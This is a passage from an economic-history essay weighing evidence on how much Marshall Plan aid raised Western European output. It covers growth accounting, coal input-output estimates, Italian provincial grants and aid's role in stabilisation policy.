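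The new methods also did not spread to other firms. Trained firms had little reason to share them with competitors, and 88 percent of the managers who had visited the United States were still with the same company fifteen years later. This may help explain why Broadberry and Crafts found no effect of the missions across whole British industries.

Know-how spread further in the United States. *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, a re-examination of an earlier study by Bianchi and Giorcelli, summarises their finding that wartime Training Within Industry (TWI) courses also benefited other firms in participants' supply chains. A national programme might therefore achieve more if it reached suppliers and customers as well as individual firms.

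It would also need many more American companies to teach visitors. The number of Italian firms that could take part each year depended partly on how many American companies would host them, and other European countries were competing for the same places. There were about five American hosts for every Italian firm that received management training.

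## How much output did American goods and money add?

American goods and money probably raised Western Europe's output by no more than a few percent. That figure includes the effects of extra investment and fewer shortages, but not any effect the aid had by changing government policy. Industrial output in the participating countries rose by 55 percent between 1947 and 1951, so the aid directly explains only a small part of the recovery. Some industries and districts gained much more than the average.

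### Milward's case that the effects were small

The historian Alan Milward argued in 1984 that Europe would have recovered at much the same pace without the Marshall Plan. Ritschl puts the aid at barely more than 2.5 percent of the recipient countries' national product and less than a fifth of what they invested.

Much of the repair work was also finished before the aid arrived. De Long and Eichengreen found that Western Europe's railways carried 97 percent of their pre-war freight in the last quarter of 1946, more than a year before the first Marshall shipment.

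Growth also did not speed up when the plan began. Eichengreen and Uzan (1992) report in *The Marshall Plan* that Europe's industrial output rose by 15 percent between 1946 and 1947, 16 percent the next year and 14 percent the year after. This steady growth is weak evidence that American aid added little output, though, because aid had flowed at a similar rate before 1948 and Europe may have depended on it throughout.

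### Growth accounting

Growth accounting divides the growth of output between capital, labour and efficiency. Crafts uses the standard formula:

growth of output = α × growth of capital + β × growth of labour + growth of TFP

The number α is the percentage by which output rises when the capital stock grows by 1 percent. Crafts sets it at 0.35 and assumes the capital stock is worth two years' output.

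Take an economy with a yearly output of 100 and capital of 200. It receives aid worth 2 percent of its output and invests all of it. Capital grows by an extra 2, or 1 percent, and output by an extra 0.35 percent. After four years of such aid, output is about 1.4 percent higher than it would have been.

Crafts treats 0.35 points a year as the maximum because recipients spent much of the aid on food and other consumption, which freed only some of their own money for investment. On these assumptions, the true figure is between zero and 0.35.

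The table applies the same calculation to individual countries, using the aid shares given earlier. The last column shows how much industrial output grew, based on figures in Eichengreen and Uzan.

| Country | Aid as a share of GDP (percent) | Most it could add to yearly growth (percentage points) | Rise in industrial output, 1947 to 1951 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5.7 | 1.00 | 169 |
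| Netherlands | 4.0 | 0.70 | 56 |
| Norway | 2.5 | 0.44 | 33 |
| Italy | 2.3 | 0.40 | 54 |
| France | 2.2 | 0.39 | 39 |
| United Kingdom | 1.8 | 0.32 | 32 |
| West Germany | 1.5 | 0.26 | 212 |

West Germany received the least aid relative to the size of its economy, yet its industrial output tripled. By the same measure, the Netherlands received far more than Italy but grew at almost the same rate. Eichengreen and Uzan compared aid with GDP growth across countries and found no statistically significant relationship. But this simple comparison can't establish whether aid raised growth, because West Germany and Austria had fallen furthest and had the most room to rebound.

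### What the aid did to investment

Crafts' assumptions imply that each extra dollar of capital raises output by 17.5 cents a year. This figure may be too low for a damaged economy, where repairing one machine can restart a whole production line. Eichengreen and Uzan instead estimated the return from actual outcomes.

The estimates come from data on sixteen industrial countries, mostly for 1948 to 1954. Some of these countries, such as Canada and Australia, received no Marshall aid. A first equation related each country's investment to the aid it had received the year before, allowing for other influences, including how poor the country was relative to the United States, how far it had recovered since 1938 and how fast its population and prices were rising. Aid worth 2 percent of national product raised investment by 0.7 percent of national product, or roughly 36 cents for each dollar of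 aid. In a second equation, which related investment to growth, this extra investment raised growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

This result is close to Crafts' figure but doesn't confirm it, because the two calculations rest on different assumptions. Crafts assumes that countries invested every dollar of aid and earned an ordinary return. Eichengreen and Uzan found that countries invested about 36 cents of each dollar and earned about 43 cents a year on each dollar invested. If countries had invested 36 cents of each dollar and earned the ordinary return, aid worth 2 percent of output would have added only 0.13 percentage points to growth.

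The high return is the less certain part of the result. It depends on leaving out Norway, which invested an exceptionally large share of its income without growing exceptionally fast. Much of Norway's investment went into merchant ships and hydroelectric dams, which in the case of the dams took a long time to pay off. In several other versions of the growth equation, investment had no statistically significant effect.

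The same article also contains a much lower estimate. Eichengreen and Uzan simulated the combined effect of aid through investment, foreign trade and government spending, and found that it added less than 0.1 percent to output on average in the first two years. This estimate is probably lower because their growth equation gave investment a weaker effect.

De Long and Eichengreen's estimate is at the high end. They assume aid of 3 percent of national income, which raises investment by one percentage point and growth by half a point a year. Over four years, this makes national income about 2 percent higher. If aid were 2 percent of national income and added 0.3 points to growth each year, the gain would be about 1.2 percent.

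A 2 percent gain in output was too small to turn stagnation into a boom, but it was a good return on the money. Four years of aid at 3 percent of income a year adds up to 12 percent of one year's income. If the gain lasted, it would repay that sum in six years.

Eichengreen and Uzan also found a much larger effect that investment could not explain. When they let aid influence growth directly, they estimated that Austria's 1948 aid, worth 7 percent of its national product, added about 7 percentage points to its growth the following year. They attribute the effect mainly to changes in policy, but most of it was temporary. In one version of the estimate, aid worth 2 percent of output raised growth by 1.2 points the following year and lowered it by 0.8 points the year after.

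In a comment published with the article, Crafts asked whether the equations had fully allowed for reconstruction and catching up. If badly damaged countries received more aid and were also set to rebound, some of the growth credited to aid would have happened anyway. This doubt is serious, especially for Austria.

### Why a few dollars might matter more

The calculations so far treat a dollar of aid like any other dollar. But Europe was short of dollars in particular, and some American goods had no ready substitute.

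Eichengreen and Uzan use a "three-gap" model, in which a shortage of savings, foreign currency or public money for things like roads can limit growth. Suppose a firm has the savings to build a $1 million plant but cannot get the dollars to buy $200,000 of American motors. If aid pays for the motors, the firm can build the whole plant, so each dollar of aid makes five dollars of investment possible. If the firm lacks savings instead, aid raises investment only by the part of the aid that people save.

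One bicycle maker, for example, had enough local money but no way to buy ball bearings abroad. It was about to close when $1,200 of Marshall aid paid for bearings flown in from the United States.

Eichengreen and Uzan found little evidence that such cases had much effect on whole economies. A dollar of aid allowed a country to increase its current-account deficit by only 12 cents, and larger deficits had no clear effect on growth. The current account covers trade in goods and services, along with income from abroad.

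The economist Martin Hellwig objected that a country's total balance hides the shortage of dollars. Belgium, for example, could sell coal and steel to its neighbours and run only a small overall deficit, but still lack the dollars to buy the raw materials its factories needed from America and elsewhere outside Europe. Hellwig's objection is convincing, and it strengthens the case for calculations based on physical shortages.

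### The coal calculation

Coal was the worst shortage. Western Europe used 460 million tons of hard coal in 1938 but mined only 400 million in 1948. During the Marshall Plan, about 7 percent of the coal it used came from the United States.

De Long and Eichengreen ask what would have happened without this coal. They assume that half of national product came from industries that burned coal, and that these industries could neither use it more efficiently nor switch to another fuel. Losing 7 percent of the coal would then stop 7 percent of production in that half of the economy:

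0.07 × 0.5 = 0.035, or 3.5 percent of national product

De Long and Eichengreen put the loss at no more than 3 percent, slightly less than their own figures imply. Eichengreen and Uzan use the same assumptions and get 3.5 percent. Both estimates depend heavily on the guess that half the economy needed coal. If the share were three-quarters, the loss would be 5.25 percent.

This calculation also ignores the links between industries. Less coal might mean less steel, and a steel shortage might stop factories that burn hardly any coal.

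### Input-output analysis and the Italian case

Input-output analysis traces these links, starting from a table of how much each industry buys from every other industry. Suppose that making $100 of machinery takes $5 of coal and $20 of steel, and that making $100 of steel takes $30 of coal. Making the $20 of steel takes $6 of coal, so the machinery needs $11 of coal altogether. Counting only the coal used in the machine works would miss more than half of that total.

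For a whole economy, economists write

x = Ax + d

Here x lists the output of each industry, and A shows how much of each input an industry needs per unit of output. Ax is therefore what industries use up in production. The remainder, d, is final demand, meaning what goes to households, government, investment and exports. Solving for x gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹d

where I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1 for tables of this kind. The solution gives the total output, including all the indirect inputs, needed to meet any final demand. If coal is scarce, final demand has to shrink until the economy needs no more coal than it has.

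De Long and Eichengreen applied this to Italy, which imported three-quarters of its coal in 1950. They used a table of sixteen sectors for that year, prepared by an American aid mission led by the economist Hollis Chenery, and removed the $72 million of coal that Italy imported during the Marshall Plan. In their calculation, the shortage spread to steel, oil refining and transport. Industry lost 6.8 percent of a year's production and transport 7.3 percent. Because the two sectors made up less than half of the economy, national product fell by 3.2 percent of one year's output.

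De Long and Eichengreen present the Italian result as agreeing with their simpler calculation, but the two seem to measure different things. The simpler calculation estimates that output is 3.5 percent lower for as long as the coal is missing. The Italian result is a loss of 3.2 percent of a single year's output from losing coal that arrived over several years, so the average loss per year would be smaller.

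It is also puzzling that De Long and Eichengreen count no loss in farming or services. They write that they reduced final demand for every sector in the same proportion, which should have lowered output everywhere. If farming and services had each shrunk by about 7 percent, national product would have fallen by about 7 percent too.

### Why the coal estimates may be too high or too low

Most of the assumptions exaggerate the loss. Factories could have saved fuel or switched to oil. Workers and machines that one industry no longer needed could have moved to another, but the Italian calculation leaves them idle. It also cuts every use of coal equally, although a government would probably have supplied steelworks and power stations first.

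The most important omission is that governments could have spent their own dollars differently. Without American aid, a government could have kept buying coal by buying less tobacco and fewer consumer goods. Living standards would have fallen, but factories could have kept running. De Long and Eichengreen therefore think the losses from all shortages together would probably have been smaller than their figure for coal alone.

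This is plausible for France or Britain in 1949, but less so for a hungry country. Eichengreen and Uzan cite United Nations estimates that in 1946 more than 140 million Europeans received fewer than 2,000 calories a day, and another 100 million fewer than 1,500. A physically active man needed at least 3,200. Paul Hoffman, the head of the ECA, told senators that sometimes the most useful aid was "a little more food to get a little more work out of people." Food, feed and fertiliser made up 43 percent of West Germany's aid. Cutting food imports to pay for imported coal could have left a country's own miners too weak to dig coal.

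The calculations also remove only one product. Without aid, a country might have run short of coal, cotton, oil and food in the same year, and its government could not have protected supplies of all four. De Long and Eichengreen did not calculate the combined loss. They judged that it would have been small because they expected markets to adapt well. They accept that shortages may have mattered a great deal earlier, as in the winter of 1947.

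### Cotton and electricity in West Germany

The economic historians Knut Borchardt and Christoph Buchheim studied particular industries instead of national totals. They were responding to the view, associated with Werner Abelshauser, that the West German economy had recovered a long way before American aid arrived. According to Ritschl, they argued that raw materials bought under the plan sped up the recovery of manufacturing. Crafts reports that they considered the plan important for supplying the cotton industry and the counterpart funds important for investment in electricity.

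An industry can depend on aid more than the whole economy does, as West Germany's cotton mills did. The country could not grow cotton and had few dollars to buy it. Raw cotton made up 19 percent of its aid, or roughly $260 million. Even a mill with trained spinners and sound machines produces nothing without cotton, so the aid supported the spinners' wages and the mill's profits in addition to supplying the cotton.

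Electricity is a different case, because the counterpart funds could only direct German money to power stations that would otherwise have received less. This could be valuable, since a shortage of power holds back every industry that uses it. But the net gain from building a power station is its benefit minus what the same workers and materials could have produced elsewhere.

Ritschl notes that national averages could mislead if supplies like these kept important industries running. He adds that most such effects were probably temporary and that their size is uncertain. They are especially hard to isolate in West Germany because, as Hellwig pointed out, the country also introduced a new currency, reformed its economic controls and escaped earlier Allied plans to reduce its heavy industry. Borchardt and Buchheim make a good case that aid mattered to these two industries, but this doesn't show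 that aid caused West Germany's rapid growth.

### Reconstruction money in Italian provinces

Italy offers better statistical evidence on local effects. *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2023) studied 14,912 public works projects that the plan financed there. About half the money went to transport, and most of the rest to public buildings and sanitation. Provinces that received more money went on to produce more food and have more industrial jobs.

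Officials might have sent more money to provinces that were about to grow anyway, or to poor ones that were likely to grow slowly. Bianchi and Giorcelli avoided this problem by using differences in wartime bombing. Early in the war, Allied aircraft attacked industrial cities. After Italy changed sides in 1943, they increasingly bombed roads, railways and troops to help their armies advance. The locations of these later raids depended mostly on the fighting. Of 22 measures of a province's pre-war economy, only the number of tractors was clearly related to the later bombing, while 16 were clearly related to the earlier raids.

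Heavily bombed provinces had more damage to repair and therefore received more money. An extra 1,681 tons of bombs, one standard deviation, was associated with 22 percent more in grants. Bianchi and Giorcelli used only the differences in grants that the bombing predicted. If a heavily bombed province received $10 million more than a similar neighbour and later harvested 10 million kilograms more grain, they would attribute one kilogram to each dollar.

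The average province received $79 million, in 2010 dollars. An extra $29 million had these effects after 1952:

| Outcome | Change compared with the pre-war average |
|---|---|
| Wheat and maize production | 22 percent higher |
| Agricultural workers | 23 percent fewer |
| Tractors | 1,956 more, from an average of 454 |
| Industrial firms | 29 percent more, mostly with ten employees or fewer |
| Industrial workers | 62 percent more |
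| Service workers | 36 percent more |

Better transport seems to explain part of the increase in output. An extra $15 million for transport shortened the average road or rail distance from a town to the provincial capital by 22 kilometres. The shorter distances account for 58 percent of the increase in grain, but only about 15 percent of the increase in grapes and wine. Production of peaches, which spoil quickly, rose by 700 percent, while production of walnuts, which keep for months, showed no significant change. It makes sense that perishable crops gained more, but it is hard to believe that a moderately larger grant made peach production eight times as high.

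The most heavily bombed provinces spent 80 percent of their grants on new infrastructure, such as a second railway track, while the least bombed spent only 2 percent. The results may therefore reflect the benefits of modern design more than those of repair. They also suggest that local problems did not show up in De Long and Eichengreen's railway figures. American surveys classed 77 percent of Italian roads and 44 percent of railways as unusable after the war, including undamaged stretches cut off from the network.

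The method works only if the bombing affected later growth through the grants alone. Farm output began to diverge across provinces only after the first large transport projects opened, which supports this assumption. But heavily bombed provinces might also have attracted more money from the Italian government. When Bianchi and Giorcelli allowed for government spending, the effect on the number of industrial firms shrank, but most other results barely changed. The evidence for local gains is fairly strong, though some of the figures look too large.

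### How local gains can be large and national gains small

A shortage can ruin an industry without greatly changing national output. If textile mills produce 3 percent of a country's output and lose a third of their production for lack of cotton, national output falls by 1 percent, but a town full of spinning mills could lose most of its income.

The Italian results cannot be added up into a national gain, because they compare provinces within the same region. Suppose output rises from 100 to 120 in a province that receives a large grant, and from 100 to 110 in its neighbour. If neither would have grown without aid, the aid added 30 in total. If both would have reached 115 anyway, the aid added nothing in total, and better roads merely moved business from one province to the other. The difference between the provinces is 10 in both cases. Bianchi and Giorcelli also had no GDP figures for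 each province.

The grants were probably mostly counterpart lire, since American aid reached Italy mainly as goods. If so, the study measures what happened where the Italian government spent this money. It does not measure what American wheat, coal and cotton added to the country as a whole.

The two kinds of study also cover different periods. In 1951 industrial employment was no higher in provinces that received larger grants than in others. By 1961 it was clearly higher, and the gap peaked in 1971 before shrinking. Eichengreen and Uzan's data stop in the mid-1950s, too early to include most of these gains.

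### Why the estimates assume continued trade

All these estimates remove American aid but assume that countries could still buy American goods. Suppose a country buys $100 million of goods from the United States, paying for $60 million with its own earnings and $40 million with aid. If the aid stopped, the country could still choose which $60 million of goods to buy, and would probably keep the cotton, coal and spare parts and give up the tobacco. If the United States supplied nothing at all, the country would lose all $100 million of goods, including parts that nobody else made.

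According to the German economic research institute DIW, West Germany imported about $2.3 billion of goods in 1949 and exported $1.15 billion, and American aid covered most of the difference. If West Germany had lost only the aid and nobody else had filled the gap, it would have had to halve its imports or quickly export far more, a much greater shock than losing 7 percent of its coal.

The small national estimates depend on Europe being able to keep buying what it needed most. Growth accounting assumes that a country with savings can turn them into working machines, some of which had to come from America. The argument that governments could have protected coal supplies assumes that coal was still for sale. Even the Italian provinces with small grants belonged to a country that could import cotton and machinery. Losing the American economy as a supplier would have reduced output much more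 than losing its grants, but none of these studies estimates the loss.

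## Did American aid matter mainly by changing European policy?

American aid probably did more for growth by changing European policy than by paying for goods, but nobody has measured how much more. De Long and Eichengreen argue that the aid allowed governments to end inflation, lift wartime controls and open their economies to trade without deep cuts in living standards. They describe the Marshall Plan as a structural adjustment programme, meaning aid given in return for economic reforms.

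The argument starts from the financial disorder of 1947. Governments spent more than they collected in taxes, and central banks printed money to cover the gap. Officials tried to hold prices down by law, so farmers and manufacturers held back their goods. Workers who could find little to buy had little reason to work hard for wages. Removing the price limits would bring the goods back, but inflation would continue unless the government also balanced its budget. Together, these steps meant higher food prices, higher taxes, and smaller gains for workers and owners.

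The shortage of dollars made these choices harder. Without aid, a government would have had to shrink its economy until people bought fewer imports, or strictly ration them. De Long and Eichengreen think rationing was a real danger because the Depression had destroyed much of Europe's faith in markets.

### Why groups wait for each other to pay

Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, explain why inflation can continue long after everyone agrees that it must end. They treat the dispute over who will pay to end it as a war of attrition, a model from biology in which two animals fight over a prize until one gives up. In politics, the prize is a smaller share of the taxes needed to balance the budget. Inflation hurts every group, but none knows how long its rivals can hold out, so each waits in the hope that another will give in first and pay more.

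Suppose that ending inflation requires 12 billion francs in new taxes. Whichever group gives in first, workers or property owners, will pay 9 billion, and the other will pay 3 billion, so winning saves a group 6 billion. If each month of inflation costs the workers 0.6 billion, they should hold out as long as they see more than a 10 percent chance that the owners will give in during the next month (0.6 ÷ 6). As the months pass, each side learns that its rival is tougher than it had hoped, and eventually one concedes.

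Suppose American aid covers 4 billion of the cost and the groups split the rest in the same proportions. The loser pays 6 billion and the winner 2 billion, so winning is worth only 4 billion. The workers now need a 15 percent chance of winning to justify another month of waiting, so they will probably settle sooner.

Aid can also delay a settlement. If it arrives before any settlement and reduces the workers' monthly loss to 0.4 billion, the threshold falls back to 10 percent and they have no more reason to settle than before. A promise of later aid can be worse. If the money will come in three months, waiting for it saves workers 3 billion, because they pay 6 billion instead of 9 billion, and they lose only 1.8 billion to inflation. Aid is therefore most likely to speed up a settlement if it comes quickly and only to countries that have agreed to stabilise.

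De Long and Eichengreen use similar reasoning to explain how aid worth about 2.5 percent of national income could matter so much. If the claims of all groups added up to 105 percent of what the economy produced, the aid would halve the cuts they had to accept, and if the claims came to 107.5 percent, it would remove a third of the cuts. The aid might therefore have been large enough to settle the dispute over these claims even though it was too small to finance a boom.

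Later evidence supports the model better than it supports the role of outside help. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) found, in a large sample of countries, that governments were more likely to stabilise during a crisis, just after taking office, or when they had a strong majority. Outside inducements, such as International Monetary Fund programmes, had at best a weak effect. However, countries often turn to the Fund when they are already in deep trouble, which could hide some of its benefit.

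### Italy and France

Italy's government was deadlocked in 1946, with a Communist as finance minister and a political opponent of his as treasury minister. By the end of 1946, prices were rising at about 60 percent a year. In February 1947 the Bank of Italy proposed requiring banks to hold larger reserves, so that they would lend less to firms that were hoarding raw materials. The government did nothing about the proposal for months.

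On 31 May 1947 Prime Minister Alcide De Gasperi formed a new government without the Communists and Socialists. In August it adopted the reserve rules, which took effect on 30 September, and prices began to fall in October. This sequence fits the model if the Left's departure counts as a concession. Martinez Oliva (2005), in *The Italian Stabilization of 1947*, suggests that the Communist leader, Palmiro Togliatti, may have preferred to let others take responsibility for unpopular measures.

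Marshall aid came too late to end Italy's inflation. Italy's dollar reserves had fallen from $125 million to $9 million by September, and its officials asked the US Treasury Secretary for emergency help, but he replied that he could not act without Congress. Donato Menichella, the Bank of Italy's director general, later credited the stabilisation to the interim aid and the prospect of the Marshall Plan, but Congress did not approve the interim aid until December. The expectation of aid may still have helped. In May, Marshall had promised De Gasperi moral support and a serious effort to meet Italy's financial needs, which strengthened De Gasperi politically. Martinez Oliva concludes that the United States never intervened directly in the stabilisation, but that Marshall aid later made it less painful to sustain.

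Part of the delay may also have been a choice rather than the result of deadlock. According to Asso and Messori (2025), in *Luigi Einaudi, Governor of the Bank of Italy (1945-1948)*, Einaudi put off stabilisation until 1947 so that plentiful bank loans could support the recovery.

France took similar measures but ended its inflation a year later. In December 1947 the finance minister, René Mayer, proposed a balanced budget, wage adjustments and looser price controls, but prices did not level off until November 1948, according to Chélini's *American influence on price stabilisation and currency fluctuations in Post-War France (1945-1958)*. During 1948 the United States refused to release French counterpart funds until a new government promised to keep working towards a balanced budget. French officials were outraged, but they raised taxes. *Financial Aid to France*, a news report of 23 September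 in the Papers Past archive, said that Hoffman had agreed to release the money. The timing suggests that American pressure helped, although harvests were also improving.

Casella and Eichengreen (1991), in *Halting Inflation in Italy and France After World War II*, argue that the measures alone cannot explain why prices stabilised, because Italy and France had such similar policies but stabilised a year apart. In their view, inflation ended in each country when the Left accepted defeat, and the Marshall Plan helped by reducing the sacrifice involved in conceding. They attribute the French delay to the political climate and an ambitious public investment programme.

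This is plausible, but two cases are too few to separate the effects of the political defeat from those of the tighter credit and higher taxes that came with it. Counterpart funds also helped pay for France's investment programme, so American aid may have both prolonged French inflation and helped to end it.

### The comparison with the 1920s

Europe suffered more damage in the Second World War than in the First, yet it recovered faster. By 1946, income per person in the three largest Western European economies had fallen at least 25 percent below its pre-war level, one and a half times the drop by 1919. Within six years of the war's end, it was more than 10 percent above the pre-war level. De Long and Eichengreen calculate that the same recovery took sixteen years after the First World War.

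Political conflict caused many of the setbacks of the 1920s. Coal output fell in 1921, when central banks pushed prices down and a recession spread from the United States. It fell again when France occupied the Ruhr in a dispute over German reparations, and once more in 1926, when British miners stopped work over wage cuts.

France's budget dispute in those years is Alesina and Drazen's textbook example of a war of attrition, in which the loser eventually accepts terms it had earlier refused. In 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 percent for everyone. Conservatives, who wanted taxes on consumption, and Socialists, who wanted a tax on wealth, together blocked the plan. Eighteen months of inaction followed, while inflation rose and money left the country. Raymond Poincaré ended the crisis in 1926 with a programme much like the one he had put forward in 1924.

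The comparison with the decade after the First World War shows that politics can hold back a recovery even when foreign money is available. American investors lent more than $1 billion a year abroad in that decade, mostly to Europe. But the comparison cannot show how much the Marshall Plan contributed after 1945, because much else had changed. Both Left and Right remembered where the earlier conflicts had led, and governments no longer tried to force prices back to their pre-war level.

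Conflict also explains only part of France's eight years of inflation. In *Why didn't France follow the British Stabilization after World War One?*, Bordo and Hautcoeur (2003) calculate that France's debt, deficit and excess money made it impossible to bring prices back to their pre-war level immediately after the war. They think France could have stabilised at a lower exchange rate in early 1924, so the avoidable delay was closer to two years than eight.

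### The comparison with Argentina

Argentina was still as rich as the large countries of continental Europe in 1950. By 1960 it was poorer than Italy, and its income per person was less than two-thirds of that in France or West Germany. It had access to the same growing world economy, so De Long and Eichengreen blame its policies.

President Juan Perón raised urban wages and made farmers sell to government boards at low prices. Farmers produced less while city dwellers ate more, which left less food to export. By the early 1950s the real value of Argentina's exports was 60 percent of its level in the late 1930s, and the country was short of foreign currency. Letting the currency fall, borrowing abroad or cutting spending would each have hurt Perón's supporters or contradicted his nationalism, so his government rationed imports. It gave priority to materials for existing factories, then to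 consumption, and left machinery until last. Equipment became so expensive that each peso saved bought less than half a peso's worth of investment.

Like Argentina, Western Europe in 1947 had militant urban workers, economic nationalism, sharp class divisions and officials used to controlling trade. The comparison shows that a fairly rich country without war damage could stagnate under bad policies, but not that Europe would have adopted those policies without American aid. Argentina also depended on farm exports, so low food prices cost it foreign currency, whereas most of Western Europe imported food and sold manufactured goods.

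Controls also did not disappear fastest where aid was largest. Chélini reports that Belgium ended rationing in 1947, before the plan began, while Britain, the largest recipient, kept rationing into the 1950s.

### How much leverage did the United States have?

The United States attached policy requirements to its aid, a practice known as conditionality. Every recipient had to sign an agreement, and De Long and Eichengreen write that these conditions left Western Europeans with no choice. But the *Economic Cooperation Agreement between the United States of America and France* (1948), signed in Paris, was much weaker than this suggests. France promised only its "best endeavors" to stabilise the currency, balance the budget "as soon as practicable" and cooperate in reducing trade barriers.

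The veto over counterpart funds gave the Americans more power. In West Germany they delayed releasing funds until the state railway had cut its spending to match its revenue. They could also change the aid itself, as when Britain lost its timber allocation after its government began building public housing.

But the United States needed its allies too much to press them hard. Withholding money from France or Italy for long might have brought down the moderate governments it wanted to protect from the communists. The historian Charles Maier, quoted in The American Interest (2018), writes that American leaders repeatedly postponed demands for austerity in both countries and let aid cover their budget deficits. *America's Feeble Weapon* (Esposito, 1994) similarly finds that French and Italian recovery policies often clashed with American goals.

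Britain was also too important an ally to coerce. De Long and Eichengreen say that the United States pressed the Labour government to delay and reduce nationalisation. Crafts cites research that found no serious American attempt to do this, and the government nationalised extensively in any case.

De Long and Eichengreen point out that growth was fastest in West Germany, where American influence was strongest, and slowest in Britain, where it was weakest. This is weak evidence that American influence raised growth, because West Germany also had far more room to rebound than Britain.

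### Wages, investment and the Swedish case

De Long and Eichengreen also credit the plan with encouraging a "social contract" between workers and employers. Workers would accept smaller wage rises now if firms invested the extra profits, because better equipment would raise wages later. Firms would invest if they expected wages to stay moderate. Each side needed to trust the other, since workers would lose out if owners kept the profits. American officials encouraged unions to put productivity before redistribution and gave money to non-communist unions.

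Sweden shows that a country could reach such a bargain without this help. It received aid worth only 0.4 percent of its GDP, and Crafts notes that the Marshall Plan played no part in developing its system of national wage bargaining. In Italy, wages stayed moderate mainly because many people were leaving the countryside for work. These bargains were also fragile, because both sides had to care enough about future gains to give up something immediately. Fixed exchange rates, limits on moving capital abroad and rapid technical progress made that sacrifice easier in the 1950s, and probably did more than the aid to keep the bargains in place.

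### Trade and the German question

If American aid had a large long-term effect, it most likely came through trade. Crafts cites an estimate that European integration had raised incomes by nearly 20 percent by the mid-1970s, and regards integration as perhaps the main way the plan increased efficiency. The United States helped start integration by supporting the EPU. It had also wanted a free-trade customs union and an early return to convertible currencies, but got neither because the British and French negotiated a more limited arrangement.

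The plan accounts for only part of the 20 percent. By the early 1950s most countries had repaired their industries and adjusted their exchange rates, and the dollar shortage was disappearing, so they could probably have opened their trade without the plan. Even Spain, which stayed outside it, opened its trade in 1959. If the plan brought freer trade forward by five years, its contribution was mainly the extra income from those years.

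Germany was the hardest problem to solve without the United States. Its neighbours needed German coal and machinery but feared a strong Germany, and they had large claims against it for reparations and wartime debts. France's postwar plan would have moved the centre of European heavy industry from the Ruhr to France. Ritschl sees the Marshall Plan as a way to commit all these countries to cooperation. The United States linked aid to freer trade within Europe and the rebuilding of West Germany, and it suspended reparations and war debt claims while Germany remained divided. This is a stronger case for American influence than the budget conditions, because no European government could have given the others the same assurance.

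### Crafts' verdict

Crafts concludes that the plan's indirect effects were probably much larger than its direct ones, and that it "surely was helpful", though he cannot say how much difference it made. Its recipients had capable governments, skilled workers and long experience of markets, and many of their leaders already wanted the reforms, so a small amount of aid could tip the balance toward reform. De Long and Eichengreen agree that the aid did no more than tip that balance.

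Measuring the effect of aid would require knowing how much longer inflation would have lasted without it, and how much each extra month would have reduced output. It would also require estimating when Europe would have opened its trade and accepted Germany's recovery without it. Crafts says the missing comparison is between the Marshall Plan and a realistic alternative route to freer trade, which nobody has measured.

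### What the United States had to provide

The United States needed spare resources to influence policy in this way. The aid cost a little over 1 percent of its national product a year, an amount it could give without causing shortages at home. If Americans had also been short of food, coal and cotton, sending these goods abroad would have started the same dispute among them over who should make the sacrifice.

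It also needed a currency that others trusted. The United States fixed the dollar at $35 an ounce of gold, and other countries fixed their currencies to the dollar. Governments that wanted to avoid devaluation had to limit inflation, so workers and firms had more reason to expect price rises to be temporary. Some countries still devalued, and France changed its exchange rate several times in 1948 and 1949. But the dollar held its value much better than the franc. Between 1938 and 1958, American prices doubled, while French prices rose thirtyfold.

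European exporters needed American customers as well. Strong demand in the United States, especially during the Korean War, helped prevent a slump like that of the 1930s. If the United States had closed its market, Europe would have found it much harder to earn dollars and replace aid with exports.

Finally, Europeans had to believe that American support would last. The United States had withdrawn from Europe after the First World War, and another withdrawal seemed likely when the Republicans won Congress in 1946. The Marshall Plan let governments expect several years of aid, and American troops stayed in Europe, which made it safer for France to accept a stronger Germany. *America at 250*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast with the economist Benn Steil, counts security and cooperation among allies as keys to the plan's success.

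## What did Europe still have of its own?

Western Europe came out of the war with most of its factories, machines and skilled workers. Even West German industry had more factories and equipment in 1948 than before the war, and more people to run them. The region was short of food, transport, raw materials and a working system of prices, so output could rise very quickly once these returned.

### Factories and machines

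The war damaged German industry less than people assumed when they saw the ruined cities. German publications of the late 1940s put the industrial capital stock, the total value of buildings and equipment, at less than two-thirds of its pre-war level, which was too low. In *The Audit of Defeat* (2018), Tamás Vonyó explains that Allied bombers had mostly hit cities and railways, and that the early estimates overlooked how heavily German industry had invested since 1936.

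The first good evidence came from the US Strategic Bombing Survey, whose staff of more than 1,000 gathered German records. The survey estimated that German industry had 1.3 million machine tools in 1938 and 2.1 million in 1943. Economists later used its data to calculate that bombing and ground fighting destroyed 17.4 percent of West German industry's capital. They found serious damage to only 6.5 percent of its machinery, so buildings were damaged much more heavily than the machines inside them. Werner Abelshauser used these figures to argue that West Germany was poor in 1945 but not underdeveloped.

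The Allies also planned to take machinery as reparations. Their 1946 plan listed about 1,800 West German plants, but they shortened the list to 1,035 the next year and never finished the removals. They removed assets worth about 4 percent of the capital stock. Owners also stopped repairing plants that they expected to lose, which reduced the capital stock by almost another 3 percent.

Eichengreen and Ritschl (2008), in *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s*, put industrial capacity at more than a third above its 1936 level in mid-1944 and 13 percent above in 1948. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If the capital stock was 100 in 1936 and 135 in 1944, subtracting 17 for war damage and 4 for dismantling leaves 114. If those losses are percentages of the larger wartime stock, about 106 remains, still above the 1936 level. Vonyó also cites an estimate that capital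 grew by 75 percent between 1936 and 1943, but this probably counts new investment without subtracting worn-out equipment.

The average includes some heavy losses. Bombing wrecked much of the synthetic fuel industry, and the Allies dismantled almost all the aircraft factories. In East Germany, where the Soviet Union took far more, industrial capital in 1948 was only about four-fifths of its pre-war level. Capital stock figures also include an undamaged machine at full value even if its factory has no electricity, so they measure what a country could produce in good conditions.

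### Railways

Western Europe's railways loaded almost as much freight in late 1946 as in 1938. Freight also travelled further, so traffic in 1947, measured in tons multiplied by distance, was a quarter above the pre-war level. De Long and Eichengreen conclude that a lack of track and rolling stock did not significantly delay Europe's recovery.

West Germany had coal but could not transport enough of it to its factories. When the war ended, 39 percent of German locomotives and 31 percent of goods wagons were out of use. In December 1946 the canals and rivers froze, and the railways could not carry the extra freight. Ruhr miners raised their daily output by 24 percent between October and March, but stocks of coal and coke in the district grew from 318,000 tons to 1.2 million while factories elsewhere closed for lack of fuel.

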